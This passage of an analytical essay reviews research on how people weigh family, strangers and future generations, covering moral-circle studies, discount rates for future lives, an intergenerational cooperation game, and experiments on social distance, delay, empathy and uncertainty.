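Two further studies, however, suggest that something less reflective than moral belief may be involved. Conservatives were more likely to prefer tightly grouped moving shapes and liberals loosely grouped ones, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.15. Since people have no moral duties to shapes, a general liking for clear boundaries might explain part of the political difference, though the correlations are small enough that moral beliefs could also explain much of it.

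A chart from the study with the rings later spread on social media, where people misread it as proof that liberals care more about strangers, or even rocks, than about their own families. That reading is wrong partly because each ring contains the ones inside it, so choosing "all people on all continents" includes one's family. Law, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, tested the claim with three samples of Americans, about 5,100 people in all. Participants rated each kind of being separately on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, so a high rating for one did not require a low rating for another. Those who showed more concern for distant beings did not show less for people close to them, and participants across the political spectrum put close relationships first.

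When participants had only 100 points to distribute, giving more to distant groups meant giving less to close ones. Liberals then gave slightly fewer points to family and friends than conservatives did, but still gave them the most. Scores from tasks with a fixed total, such as the $1,000 division, therefore show only how much someone cares about her family relative to strangers, not whether she cares less about her family or more about strangers. Kyle Fiore Law, one of the researchers, says that politics often accounted for only 1% to 3% of the variation in concern for distant beings (Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*).

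People's judgments of others are better evidence that they see a duty to family. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young had Americans read short stories about someone who helps. In one, John sees a stranger and a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years moving into flats down the hall, and he helps only one of them move her furniture. Participants rated the helpers' moral goodness from 1 to 7. Helpers averaged 5.35 when they chose the relative and 4.91 when they chose the stranger. When only one person needed help, the ratings were slightly higher for helping a stranger (6.27) than for helping a relative (6.07), though this difference disappeared in a later experiment.

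John has had no contact with his cousin for years, so strong affection can't explain why he should help her first. A duty that comes with kinship explains it better, and participants' ratings of how far each person had met or broken an obligation accounted for the pattern. But when the helper had a role that calls for impartiality, such as a professor dealing with new students, participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger instead of a relative.

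In four studies, Law, Campbell and Gaesser found that people thought it less acceptable to help a socially distant person instead of a closer one, even when the distant person would benefit more. Participants also expected someone who helped the distant person to have worse relationships, and they cooperated less with such a helper themselves. The effect persisted when both recipients were equally far away physically, so it depended on social rather than physical distance.

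As with John's cousin, people judge partiality differently in different roles. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Should charity begin at home?* describes a survey of over 2,000 people in which the psychologist Molly Crockett and her team found that people want leaders to be impartial but are less keen on impartial spouses and friends. That preference may rest partly on a mistake. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues studied the partners, relatives and friends of people who had made real sacrifices to help strangers. They did not report worse relationships, but they also tended to be unusually altruistic themselves, so they may mind impartiality less than most people do.

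This research supports the second reading for family and friends. People endorse partiality towards them and criticise those who depart from it in ordinary life, while expecting impartiality from officials. They do not treat it as a mistake they would correct on reflection. But endorsement is weaker evidence in other cases. Respondents to the survey of 60 countries also favoured people of their own ethnic background, and did so almost as much when asked what was right. Many people who would defend putting one's mother first would call this ethnic preference a prejudice, even if sincerely held.

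### No unborn recipients

None of the questions used to calculate the universalism score concerns unborn people. The family member, friend, compatriot and stranger "from anywhere in the world" could all receive $1,000 today. The 16 rings that Waytz and colleagues used also leave out future people, although they include amoebae, aliens and rocks.

The survey's question about the environment cannot substitute for one about future generations, because it asks people to choose between places. It asks whether the government should protect the country's own environment rather than the global one. Someone could favour the global environment entirely for the sake of people alive now, or favour the national one for the sake of her country's future inhabitants.

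Law, Bae and colleagues included future generations in their newest study, both in the separate ratings and in the division of 100 points. Liberals gave future generations more of the points than conservatives did (Dolan), but this finding is about political ideology, not universalism as the survey measured it. The category is also ambiguous, because "future generations" may make a participant think of her own great-grandchildren, whom a particularist has good reason to favour.

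People who treat living strangers as equals may not do the same for unborn ones. In the survey, the correlation between domestic and foreign universalism across individuals was only 0.32, which means that the two share about 10% of their variation. If being fair to strangers at home predicts so little about being fair to foreigners, being fair to foreigners may predict just as little about how someone treats people who will be born in 2200. A universalist might also think that only living people can have claims on her, while a particularist might care a great deal about the future of her family or nation.

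The score can't confirm the hypothesis that universalists care more about the future, because someone could split the money equally in every question of the survey, score a perfect 50, and still want to give nothing to a stranger who hasn't been born yet. One more question would test the hypothesis fairly directly. Respondents could divide $1,000 between a stranger alive today and a stranger who will be born in a hundred years, assuming both have the same standard of living and are certain to get the money.

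## How much people value future lives

The Moral Expansiveness Scale allows a rough comparison between living strangers and people not yet born, because respondents can sort relatives, outsiders and people of the far future into the same four levels of moral concern. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports a series of studies using the scale, the first with 693 people recruited online.

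### Relatives, strangers and future people on one scale

In that study, respondents placed 30 people and things in the rings, from the inner circle of moral concern (3) to outside the moral boundary (0). Family and other members of respondents' own groups averaged 2.86, members of other groups 1.57, nature and animals 1.56, and future people 1.02. Only technology and artificial intelligence scored lower, at 0.44.

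The score for future people combines four items, which describe a person living 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years from now. Syropoulos and colleagues report these separately for longtermists and for everyone else (the "general population"). To identify longtermists, they asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 100, seven statements about helping and influencing the future, for periods between 1,000 and a million years ahead. They classified as longtermists the 154 people who scored at least 75 for the nearest period and no lower for the later ones.

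| Person living | General population | Longtermists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years from now | 1.37 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 years from now | 0.94 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 years from now | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| 100,000 years from now | 0.59 | 1.35 |

The last two rows account for much of the low average for future people. With both groups combined, a person living 100 years from now scored about 1.44, only slightly less than the 1.57 for members of outgroups alive today. However, outgroup members aren't quite the same as living strangers. In a shorter version of the scale that the researchers used later, one of the three outgroup members was a murderer. An ordinary foreigner would probably score higher than 1.57, so the gap between living strangers and people born in the next century may be larger than it looks.

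Among the general population, the score fell by 0.43 between 100 and 1,000 years, but by only 0.09 between 10,000 and 100,000 years. People seem to make few distinctions within the very distant future. Average scores also fell among the longtermists, who strongly agreed with longtermist ideas. They also rated future people below living outgroups.

The numbers on the rings only put them in order, so the scores can't be read as exchange rates between lives. Dividing 2.86 by 0.59 suggests that one relative is worth about five people living in 100,000 years, but nothing in the scale makes the inner circle worth three times as much as the outermost ring. The researchers could just as well have numbered the rings 0, 1, 10 and 100. Dividing the scores in the same way would also make the average item in the "nature and animals" category worth one and a half future people. Few respondents would accept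 that ratio for an apple tree or a fish, both of which the shorter version of the scale counts as nature.

Averages also hide disagreement. Future people would get an average score of 1 if every respondent put them in the outermost ring, but also if a third put them in the inner circle and the rest left them out.

People's sense of obligation falls in a similar way. In a later study of 1,166 people, Syropoulos and colleagues asked how strongly respondents felt obliged to protect future generations, even at some sacrifice today. On a scale from 0 to 100, the general population averaged 42 for people living 1,000 years ahead and 20 for people living a million years ahead. Longtermists averaged 78 and 65. In another study, the general population gave future people about 90 out of 100 for how human they would be, no matter how far ahead they lived, so doubts about their humanity can't explain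 the decline.

In *Moral Future-Thinking*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern from five studies with 1,652 participants. The further in the future someone would live, the less obligation and moral concern participants felt towards that person, and the less willing they were to help. Participants who felt more obligation and concern were also more generous towards the future, which suggests these ratings have some connection with what people do.

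The decline was steeper for socially close people than for socially distant ones, so the gap between relatives and strangers narrows as both are placed further in the future. This is compatible with Wade-Benzoni and Tost's expectation that the two kinds of distance compound. For example, if distance in time halved every rating, a relative's rating would fall by more points than a stranger's because it starts higher.

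### Whether longtermists care less about people alive now

In the first study, longtermists gave higher ratings to people alive today than the general population did. If longtermists neglected the present, as critics often say, their ratings should have been lower. Outgroups averaged 1.74 among longtermists and 1.53 among the general population, and the difference for nature was similar. In a second study, which used the shorter scale, longtermists again gave higher ratings to the present.

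In a third study, with 521 people, the difference nearly vanished. Longtermists' ratings of all present-day people and things averaged 1.65 and the general population's averaged 1.59, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When Syropoulos and colleagues repeated the study with more than twice as many people, the difference returned (1.80 against 1.57).

The researchers suggest that their third study may have been too small to detect a difference, but this is not very convincing. Across all their studies, longtermists rated present-day people and things about 0.37 standard deviations higher than others did. With 152 longtermists and 369 others, the third study had about a 97% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Either this sample was unusual or the true difference varies between samples. Still, longtermists did not rate the present lower than others did in any of the studies.

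These results answer only part of the criticism. The critics are worried about money and political attention, which are limited, but neither questionnaire makes respondents choose between present and future people. Someone who tends to rate everything highly will therefore look generous to both. Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that fewer people might count as longtermists if the statements mentioned trade-offs.

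### How many future lives equal one life now

Questions about saving lives do force a choice, as in the surveys of pollution programmes by Cropper and colleagues. The ratios they found, for periods between 5 and 100 years, are easier to compare as yearly rates. If the value of saving a life falls by the same proportion every year, and R lives saved in T years are worth one life saved now, the yearly rate d is

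d = ln(R) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 45 lives in 100 years, ln(45) is about 3.81. Dividing by 100 gives 0.038, or 3.8% a year. The median respondents' answers for all five periods were as follows.

| Years ahead | Lives saved then that equal one saved now | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 45 | 3.8% |

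The discount rate in the last column falls steeply as the period gets longer, whereas a constant rate would give the same figure in every row. If respondents had applied their five-year rate to a whole century, they would have wanted about 20 million lives saved in 100 years for each one saved now. Different groups answered for different periods, but this can't fully explain the decline, because the rate also fell within the national survey (5 and 10 years) and within the Maryland survey (25 and 100 years). As with social discounting, the decline is steep at first and then flattens.

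Even 3.8% a year is a very high discount rate for lives. Stern used 0.1% a year to allow for the risk of extinction, and at that rate 1.1 lives in 100 years would equal one life now.

Respondents disagreed strongly, which the medians do not show. About 47% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in 100 years, and 38% preferred saving 100 now to saving 4,000 in 25 years. About 10% chose the future programme even when it saved fewer lives. Many of these people were probably not comparing numbers of lives at all, and may instead have thought that each generation should solve its own problems, or that too little is being done for later generations.

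The figure for 100 years is sensitive to small changes in the responses. Half of the respondents preferred the present programme at a ratio of about 45 to one, and 47% still preferred it at 70 to one. If 3% of them had answered differently, the median could have been 70 instead of 45.

Respondents may also have thought of themselves, since a programme that starts now could save their own lives. About 40% in the national survey said they had considered the effects on themselves or their families, but these respondents were not significantly more likely to choose the present programme. Older people did discount future lives more steeply, as one would expect from self-interest. So did people with children at home when the future programme was at least 25 years away. Cropper and colleagues suggest that these parents wanted to protect their children while the children were still young.

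The most serious problem is that people's answers depend on how the question is asked. For *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Frederick (2003) gave 401 people different versions of a survey about present and future lives. The preferences he inferred varied dramatically between versions, and many versions showed no preference for present generations. He argues that each way of asking brings some considerations to mind and suppresses others.

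The pollution question shows how this could happen, since some respondents chose the present programme because they expected technology to save the later victims. If such a respondent were asked instead whether a death from pollution in 2126 would be worse than a death this year, less bad or equally bad, she would have no reason to think about technology and might well say equally bad. Both answers could be sincere, because choosing which programme to pay for now is different from judging how much a death matters.

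More respondents to the pollution question chose the present programme when the future one was further off or saved fewer people, so they were not answering at random. But Frederick's results mean that researchers who want to know how people value future lives, and governments that want to base their discount rates on public opinion, can't rely on any single question format.

*Discounting Beyond Death* (2020), an online survey of 138 people, repeated the life-saving questions and added one about later generations' standard of living. Respondents again valued welfare less the further in the future it was. They also divided welfare differently among their own descendants than among future generations in general.

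### Leaving something for the next group

People show more concern for future people when distributing resources than when choosing between lives. In *People prefer joint outcome prosocial resource distribution towards future others*, participants chose how to distribute resources between themselves and another person. As many chose a prosocial distribution when the other person lived in the future as when both lived in the present. They tended to prefer equal shares with someone in the present and the largest combined total with someone in the future.

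Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, designed a game in which players must give something up to leave enough for others. Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units, from which each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next group of five; otherwise, every later group gets nothing. After each round there is an 80% chance that another generation will play, so a game lasts five generations on average. Later players can't reward or punish earlier ones.

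A fair share is 10 units per player, half the maximum. Hauser and colleagues count the 68% of players who took 10 units or fewer as cooperators. Even so, of the 18 pools that had a second generation of players, only four survived the first generation. Two were left for the third generation and none for the fourth.

Groups can often fail even when most players cooperate. If every cooperator takes exactly 10 units and everyone else takes 20, one uncooperative player is enough to exhaust the pool. When 68% of players cooperate, the chance that all five in a group do so is 0.68 to the fifth power, or about 15%. The observed survival rate, 4 in 18 (22%), was slightly better, partly because some players took less than their fair share.

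The researchers then let each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal, so three cooperators could overrule two players who wanted to take everything. All 20 pools survived until the games ended. Players also became more restrained, with 88% proposing 10 units or less, and they no longer had to fear that others would take 20 units while they held back.

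Voting worked nearly as well when Hauser and colleagues made cooperation less attractive. Lowering the chance of another generation by 10 percentage points reduced a pool's chance of survival by 4.6 points. Lowering the amount the group could safely take from 50 to 40 units reduced it by 14.6 points. But when the vote bound only three of the five players and the other two took what they liked, most of the benefit disappeared. In simulations based on the players' actual decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations if the vote bound everyone, and 1.5% if it bound only three.

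Hauser and colleagues add that more democratic countries have more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, inequality and several other differences. That fits the experiment but is much weaker evidence, because countries differ in many ways that the comparison can't account for.

The game doesn't show that most people value their successors as much as themselves. Suppose a player believes her restraint will decide whether the pool survives. She gives up 10 units by holding back. This lets the next group, if there is one, get 50 units by taking its fair share. There is an 80% chance of another group, so her sacrifice is worth 40 units to them on average. She should therefore hold back if she values a unit for them at more than a quarter of a unit for herself. If she expects all later groups to hold back too, her sacrifice is worth about 200 units to them on average, and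 the threshold falls to a twentieth.

A player who takes 20 units may still care about whoever comes next. If she expects the others in her group to empty the pool anyway, she would give up 10 units by holding back and help nobody. Players' choices depend on what they expect of each other as well as on how much they care about those who follow.

The game is also weak evidence about very long periods. The later generations were groups of players who took part afterwards, not unborn people, so a participant might have felt about them much as she would about any other strangers in an experiment. But she could not expect anything in return from them, and in that respect her position was like that of people today who use up a resource or leave it for the next century.

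### How many people care equally about every generation

Average concern for future generations can fall with distance even if some people's concern does not. According to Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, roughly 20% of Americans report exceptionally high concern that doesn't decline as future generations become more distant. They draw this figure from earlier research, including a paper on equal concern by Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025). Earlier work with the longtermism questionnaire classed a similar share of Americans, 23.5%, as longtermists.

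The two figures measure different things. The questionnaire asks mainly whether people can and should influence the distant future, not how much future people matter, and the longtermists it identified still rated someone living in 100 years above someone living in 100,000 years. Any such percentage also depends on where researchers set the threshold, and 75 out of 100 is a fairly lenient threshold for deciding that someone cares equally about everybody.

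A trade-off between lives would be a harder test. Someone who cares equally about all generations and expects both pollution programmes to work as described should choose the one that saves more people. Cropper and colleagues found that, of the Washington-area respondents who always chose the future programme, 29% did so because it would save more lives, while 50% said they wanted to make the future better. The second reason shows concern for later generations, but not necessarily impartial concern, because it would also apply to a future programme that saved fewer people.

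About a fifth of Americans say they care equally and strongly about all generations. Saying so requires no sacrifice, so the share who would act accordingly is probably smaller.

### Americans' guesses about each other

Law and colleagues also asked whether Americans recognise how much others care about future generations. They surveyed two groups of about 500 people, chosen to resemble the American population in age, gender, race and political affiliation. One group gave its own views about the next 50 generations, counting 25 years as a generation, and the other guessed what Americans in general think.

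The first group placed each generation in a ring of the Moral Expansiveness Scale. The researchers then recorded the point at which each person's concern fell to zero and stayed there. They also asked how many future generations people should consider when society makes collective decisions, and how many generations elected officials should consider when making laws.

| Measure | Average own view, in generations | Average guess about others |
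|---|---|---|
| Point at which moral concern ends | 28.1 | 21.1 |
| Generations that society should consider | 16.8 | 13.3 |
| Generations that elected officials should consider | 15.6 | 12.6 |

On average, people's concern extended about 700 years into the future, and they guessed that others' concern ended about 175 years sooner. (The preprint gives the gap as 150 years, but the researchers' account in The Conversation gives 175, or seven generations of 25 years.) People wanted both society and government to look roughly 400 years ahead. That is more than twice as far as the seven generations in the Haudenosaunee Confederacy's principle of stewardship, which Law and Syropoulos (2025) cite as an early form of concern for later generations.

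These results don't necessarily conflict with the life-saving surveys, because someone can want officials to have people 400 years from now "in mind" and still give those people very little weight. Concern also counted as lasting for as long as a generation remained anywhere inside the moral boundary, even in the outermost ring.

The average of 700 years also matches few people's answers. The standard deviation was 21 generations on a scale that stops at 50, which is close to the largest possible for that average. With answers that varied so much, many people's concern must have ended after a few generations, while many others' must have lasted to the end of the scale or nearly so.

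Skewed answers may partly explain the finding that people underestimate how much others value future lives. On the two policy questions, the standard deviation was about as large as the average. Since answers couldn't be below zero, some people must have given very high numbers that pulled the average up, and the typical American probably gave a lower one. A participant who correctly guessed the typical answer would then appear to underestimate the average. The researchers asked about averages, but people asked to guess an average often think of a typical person.

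Some of the gap in moral concern could come from a difference in method, because one group sorted 51 generations into rings while the other estimated when other people's concern would end. On the policy questions, where both groups gave a number of generations, the gap was only about three or four. All three gaps were statistically significant but fairly small compared with the differences between individuals.

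People may also have exaggerated their own concern. Law and colleagues doubt that people pretended to care in order to fit in, because they believed that others cared less. That is a reasonable argument against conformity, but people may also want to appear more caring than average. If so, their guesses about others could be more accurate than their descriptions of themselves.

The misperception may still be real. Americans also underestimate one another's support for climate policies, and Law and colleagues argue that people who think their view is unusual may keep it to themselves, which makes it seem even rarer. Their surveys did not test whether correcting the misperception would lead people to do more for later generations. In the goods game, though, more players were willing to hold back once they knew the rest of their group would have to do the same.

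## Why concern for future people falls: time, social distance or uncertainty

On most measures, concern for future people falls as they become more distant in time. But a person born 200 years from now may also feel more socially distant than a living stranger, help is less likely to reach her, and her life is harder to imagine. Any of these differences could explain why people do less for her.

### Two equally unknown strangers

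Suppose the woman with $1,000 knows only that two people need the same medical treatment, and that one is alive now and the other will be born in 200 years.

If she has a pure time preference, she will favour the living stranger even when she is certain the money would help either of them. If her choice depends on social distance, she will favour him only if he feels closer to her. He may well, because she could feel that she shares a world with everyone now alive, including people she knows nothing about. If she is only worried about uncertainty, she will have no preference once she is convinced that both gifts would work. She might also favour the living stranger because she can picture his suffering more easily and it upsets her more.

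| Explanation | What should make her indifferent between the two | What should happen to her concern between 200 and 1,000 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | Nothing, as long as one benefit comes later | It keeps falling |
| Social distance | Feeling equally close to both | It changes little, unless later strangers feel more remote |
| Uncertainty | Equal confidence that both gifts will work | It falls only if help is less likely to work |
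| Weaker empathy | Being equally moved by both people's suffering | It falls only if suffering becomes harder to picture |

These explanations can overlap. If a later date of birth makes someone feel more remote, and people give less to those who feel remote, then time and social distance both help explain why giving falls. Researchers therefore need to measure how close people feel to each recipient. Otherwise, they could attribute any remaining preference for the living stranger to social distance, and no result would count against that explanation.

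### Greene's argument for social distance

Greene's case for reading the decline as social bias runs roughly as follows:

1. People prefer good experiences to come sooner mainly when the experiences are their own.
2. This preference is a reaction to the wait they feel, rather than to the number of hours or years on a calendar.
3. Benefits to people born after one's death are not one's own experiences, and one does no waiting for them.
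4. So time preference is probably not what lowers concern for later generations, and social distance is a better explanation.

The claim about one's own experiences has good support. In one experiment that Greene cites, the preference disappeared when people considered events in someone else's life, and in another it shrank considerably. It also shrinks for things that are bad but aren't unpleasant experiences, such as a friend talking about you behind your back.

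*Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are* (Ziegler and Tunney, 2012) reports that people chose more patiently for distant relatives than for close ones. *Intertemporal prosocial behavior* (Persson, Tinghög and Västfjäll, 2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which people divided paid work over three weeks. Participants gave extra weight to the present when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for others or weighing their own interests against someone else's.

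However, people can be impatient on behalf of others. In a conference poster, Chen (2024) reports that people prefer charities whose projects have an effect sooner, partly because delay makes a charity look less trustworthy and partly because donors don't want the beneficiaries to wait. This is consistent with Greene's argument, since a sick person alive today has to wait for treatment, whereas someone born in 2200 will not have been waiting before their birth.

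Greene imagines a choice between one cookie now and two in ten hours to show that what matters is how long a wait feels, not how long it lasts. Normally the single cookie has some appeal because it comes sooner. But suppose you are about to enter a stasis chamber, where you will be unconscious for the ten hours and feel as if a few seconds had passed. Most of that appeal then seems to go, although the two cookies are still ten hours away. A child may ask to go to bed early on Christmas Eve for the same reason, to make the wait feel shorter.

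The case is persuasive about cookies, but the person in the chamber also receives them. To test the argument about later generations, we can put the recipient in the chamber instead. Suppose a stranger alive today goes into stasis for 200 years and will need the woman's $1,000 when he wakes. He has a name, a country and living parents, and he won't feel the wait. If she would do as much for him as for a stranger who needs the money this year, her reluctance to help someone born in 200 years must come from something other than the date of the benefit. If she would do less for him, even though she was certain the money would reach him, time itself seems to matter to her. Many people would probably treat the sleeper much like any other living stranger, which favours Greene, but intuitions about such an unusual case are weak evidence.

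In Greene's own case about later generations, philosophers learn that philosophy will stop shortly after they die. Many years later, people will take it up again and read the old work. He thinks their work would still matter to the philosophers, and that the length of the gap would make no difference if later readers engaged with it in the same way. The case fits his view, although authors care about being read as well as about their readers' welfare.

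Social distance explains survey results on saving lives less well. In Cropper and colleagues' surveys, respondents discounted future lives at a much higher yearly rate over five years than over a century. Greene finds this falling rate puzzling if people discount by time, but suggests that it might make sense if they discount by social distance. That could explain the low rate over long periods, since everyone born in the distant future is a stranger. But nearly everyone whom pollution will kill five years from now is already alive and no more a stranger than this year's victims, so concern fell fastest over a period in which social distance hardly changed. Respondents' expectations about technology, or their doubts about promises of later benefits, explain this early drop better.

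Ruling out time preference would also leave uncertainty and weaker empathy as possible explanations. Greene's definition of social bias allows for differences in probability, but the surveys of the public mostly don't. He adds that attributing social bias to people is more charitable than attributing time preference between generations, which he considers arbitrary. Charity is a reason to look for a sensible motive, but people do have arbitrary preferences, and only evidence can show whether time preference is one of them.

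### A test with 5,801 students

The most direct test of the social and temporal explanations so far is a working paper by Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026), *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*. In a preregistered study, 5,801 undergraduates from 35 universities in 12 countries completed measures of social, temporal and intergenerational discounting, and of intergenerational concern.

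Students who discounted less by social distance also discounted later generations less and expressed more concern for them. The same was true of students who discounted their own delayed rewards less, but social discounting was the stronger predictor. The overall pattern held when Law and colleagues calculated discounting using other methods they had planned in advance.

We would expect this ranking if Greene is right. But temporal discounting also predicted concern for later generations, which suggests that time preference plays some part, unless discounting was standing in for some other trait.

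The paper's abstract ranks the two predictors without giving effect sizes, so it is also unclear how much stronger a predictor social discounting is. With nearly 6,000 participants, even a difference between correlations of 0.20 and 0.16 could be statistically significant. Those correlations would explain about 4% and 2.6% of the variation between students, which would do little to settle why people care less about the future.

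The comparison may also favour social discounting for reasons unrelated to distance. Social discounting tasks and many measures of intergenerational discounting ask people to give up their own money for others, so a generous student will give up more on both. Temporal discounting tasks usually involve only the student's own rewards, so generosity doesn't affect the results. If either the social or the temporal measure was noisier than the other, its correlations would also be weaker.

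Correlations between people also can't show what happens in any one person's mind. Suppose Ana is patient and generous, while Ben is neither. Ana will discount less than Ben on all three tasks, even if both care less about someone born in 200 years only because they doubt that help would reach that person. To show that social distance causes the decline, researchers would have to change how close people feel to a future person and see whether they then do more for that person.

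Law and colleagues did find signs of a general tendency like Ana's. Students whose concern for future generations was strong and didn't fall with time also discounted less by social distance and by delay. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the link between social discounting and intergenerational discounting depended on how much a student discounted delayed rewards. This result needs repeating, but it suggests that the two explanations may not be separate alternatives.

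The students come from a range of countries, but that doesn't make them representative. Social discounting can't explain much about how people treat later generations where giving doesn't fall with social distance, as in the villages in Bangladesh and Indonesia. Undergraduates are also mostly young and childless, so they may think about their descendants differently from parents and grandparents.

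### What a delay does to generosity

Rachlin and Jones found that the two kinds of discounting go together before Law and colleagues did. In their *Social discounting and delay discounting* (2008), people who discounted money for socially distant others more steeply also discounted their own delayed money more steeply, according to *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024).

However, Rachlin and Jones also found that people discounted larger sums more steeply by social distance but less steeply by delay. If both kinds of discounting came from a single tendency to neglect whatever is distant, larger sums should have changed them in the same direction.

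Yi, Charlton and colleagues (2011), in *Future altruism*, found that people favoured those close to them less strongly when rewards were delayed, although one might expect the opposite because a delay makes everything more distant. In two experiments, participants chose between hypothetical money for themselves and for someone else. Adding the same delay to both rewards made social discounting less steep, though a long delay had no more effect than a short one.

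Osiński and Karbowski (2017), in *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism*, used more widely spaced delays and did find a gradual effect. They gave 161 Polish students hypothetical choices between money for themselves and a larger sum for someone on an imagined list of 100 people. The larger sum was about $300 for some students and over $20,000 for others. The table shows the average amount students would forgo, as a percentage of what the other person would receive.

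| Place on the list | Both rewards now | Both in a month | Both in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 75% | 74% |
| 5 | 50% | 53% | 53% |
| 20 | 25% | 31% | 32% |
| 60 | 14% | 17% | 21% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% | 16% |

The five-year delay made no difference to the amount students would give up for the closest person, but raised the amount for the 100th person by 62%. A delay also lowers the value of a student's own reward, and she will give up more of it if it loses value faster than the other person's does. The increase therefore doesn't mean that students cared more about distant people because the money came later.

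Let a be the fraction of its value to a student that her own money keeps after a five-year delay, and b the same fraction for the 100th person's money. Delaying both rewards multiplies the amount she would forgo by b/a, which is 1.62 here. If the delay halves the value she places on her own money, it reduces the value she places on the other person's by only 19%. This supports Greene's claim that time preference mostly concerns oneself.

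*Delaying rewards reduces egoism bias during prosocial acts* (2026), a study of brain responses, also suggests that delay changes how people respond to their own rewards. At a later stage of the brain's response, delay reduced the effect of a reward's size, but only when the participant would receive the reward.

The result also bears on Wade-Benzoni and Tost's expectation that the two distances compound. Charlton, Yi and colleagues (2013), in *Now for Me, Later for Us?*, propose a single discount function with one factor for delay and another for social distance. The two can combine in at least two ways, which in their simplest form are

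multiplicative: v = V / [(1 + kN)(1 + hD)]

additive: v = V / (1 + kN + hD)

V, k and N mean the same as in the formula for social discounting, D is the delay, and h sets how quickly value falls as the delay grows. Suppose that kN is 5 for the 100th person, and that the delay halves the value of the student's own money, so hD is 1. Under the multiplicative formula, the delay also halves the value of the 100th person's money, so the student's choices don't change. Under the additive formula, the value of that person's money falls from V/6 to V/7, a loss of a seventh. The student would then forgo an amount equal to 29% of the other person's reward, instead of 17%.

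Osiński and Karbowski conclude that their results fit the additive formula. If the formula also holds for people not yet born, time should lower concern for a stranger much less than it lowers concern for oneself, because the stranger is already distant. Coleman and DeSteno likewise note that social distance and distance in time need not compound, since people become less sensitive to further distance once something feels remote.

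But unlike in most decisions about later generations, the recipients in these experiments were alive and would get the money within a few years. The giver's own reward was also delayed, whereas someone who pays to protect the climate bears the cost now. In an experiment that Persson and colleagues describe, participants contributed much less to a common fund when the group's benefits were delayed by a year, and more when their personal benefits were delayed instead. People may therefore look generous in delay experiments because their own sacrifice is also delayed.

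Givers may also enjoy deciding to give before they part with the money. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *Time inconsistent charitable giving*, argue that much of the value of giving comes at the time of the decision. Chopra, Falk and Graeber (2024), in *Intertemporal Altruism*, distinguish between satisfaction that comes with the choice and satisfaction that comes with its consequences. If the satisfaction is immediate and the cost is delayed, a promise to give next year is attractive even to someone whose view of the recipient hasn't changed. But delay doesn't always increase giving. In an experiment by Marco Islam of Lund University, it had no significant effect when donors had repeated contact by telephone.

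### Less distress about later suffering

People may also do less for future people because they find future suffering less upsetting. Coleman and DeSteno tested this in four experiments with 4,698 people. In the first, 399 participants read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging, in the present year or 25 years later. Those who read about the later accident felt 0.23 standard deviations less distressed, although both groups expected Mary to feel about the same amount of pain.

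A second experiment, with 672 people, gave similar results when Mary had trouble breathing. Participants again felt less distress about the later Mary (by 0.28 standard deviations), with no significant difference in how much pain they expected her to feel. But in both experiments they expected the later Mary to feel slightly less pain, by a similar amount each time. This may be a small real effect, but it would be only about half as large as the difference in distress.

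The third experiment resembles the choice between two strangers. Coleman and DeSteno let 2,448 people donate up to $20 to an air pollution charity, and carried out the decisions of five of them. Half read that donations would help people alive today, and the other half read that they would help people living 200 years from now. Average empathy was 6.03 out of 9 for present sufferers and 5.33 for future ones. Donations averaged $10.50 in the present group and $9.89 in the future group.

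People gave about 94% as much to help strangers two centuries away as to help living strangers. The difference was statistically significant but very small. Each participant saw only one version of the appeal, so nobody had to choose between a living stranger and a future one. They may have responded mainly to how worthy the charity seemed, and might have favoured the living more strongly if they had seen both versions.

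Coleman and DeSteno attribute the smaller donations to weaker empathy. In their statistical model, weaker empathy accounted for a drop of 91 cents, more than the actual difference of 61 cents, so something else must have raised donations to future people slightly. But participants reported their empathy after deciding what to donate, so some may have given less for another reason and then reported feelings that matched the gift.

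The second experiment also showed that feeling less for a future person doesn't necessarily mean believing that she matters less. Participants who had read about the later Mary felt less distress, yet agreed more strongly that future lives deserve the same value as present ones (4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.81). Perhaps imagining one future person made them think of future people as real.

If suffering in the distant future upsets people less because they picture it vaguely, picturing it in detail should make it more upsetting. In the fourth experiment, one group spent 30 seconds imagining Mary's face and the sounds she would make 200 years from now. They felt about as much empathy as people who read about a present-day Mary. However, no group imagined the present-day Mary in the same detail. Doing so might have increased empathy for her too and preserved the gap, so the experiment doesn't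 establish that vagueness causes it.

### How much uncertainty contributes

In the donation experiment, the appeal assured participants that their money would do a lot of good. In real life, people often doubt that anything they do now will help someone in 200 years. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined this doubt in six preregistered studies with 5,095 Americans.

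In the first study, 246 people chose between saving one person now for certain and saving ten people in the future with a probability between 0% and 100%. The future people lived 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years ahead. Someone who values all lives equally and wants to save as many as possible should choose the ten whenever the probability is above 10%. Participants chose the ten more often as the probability rose, but needed higher probabilities for people further in the future.

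Law and colleagues then tried to change people's feelings of certainty. They told some of their 1,803 participants that, according to experts, there was at best a 10% certainty that action today could reduce future dangers, and told the rest that it was at best 90%. Those who read the higher figure felt about 33 percentage points more certain. Their agreement with longtermist statements was about 7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, and their sense of obligation to future people was about 6 points higher.

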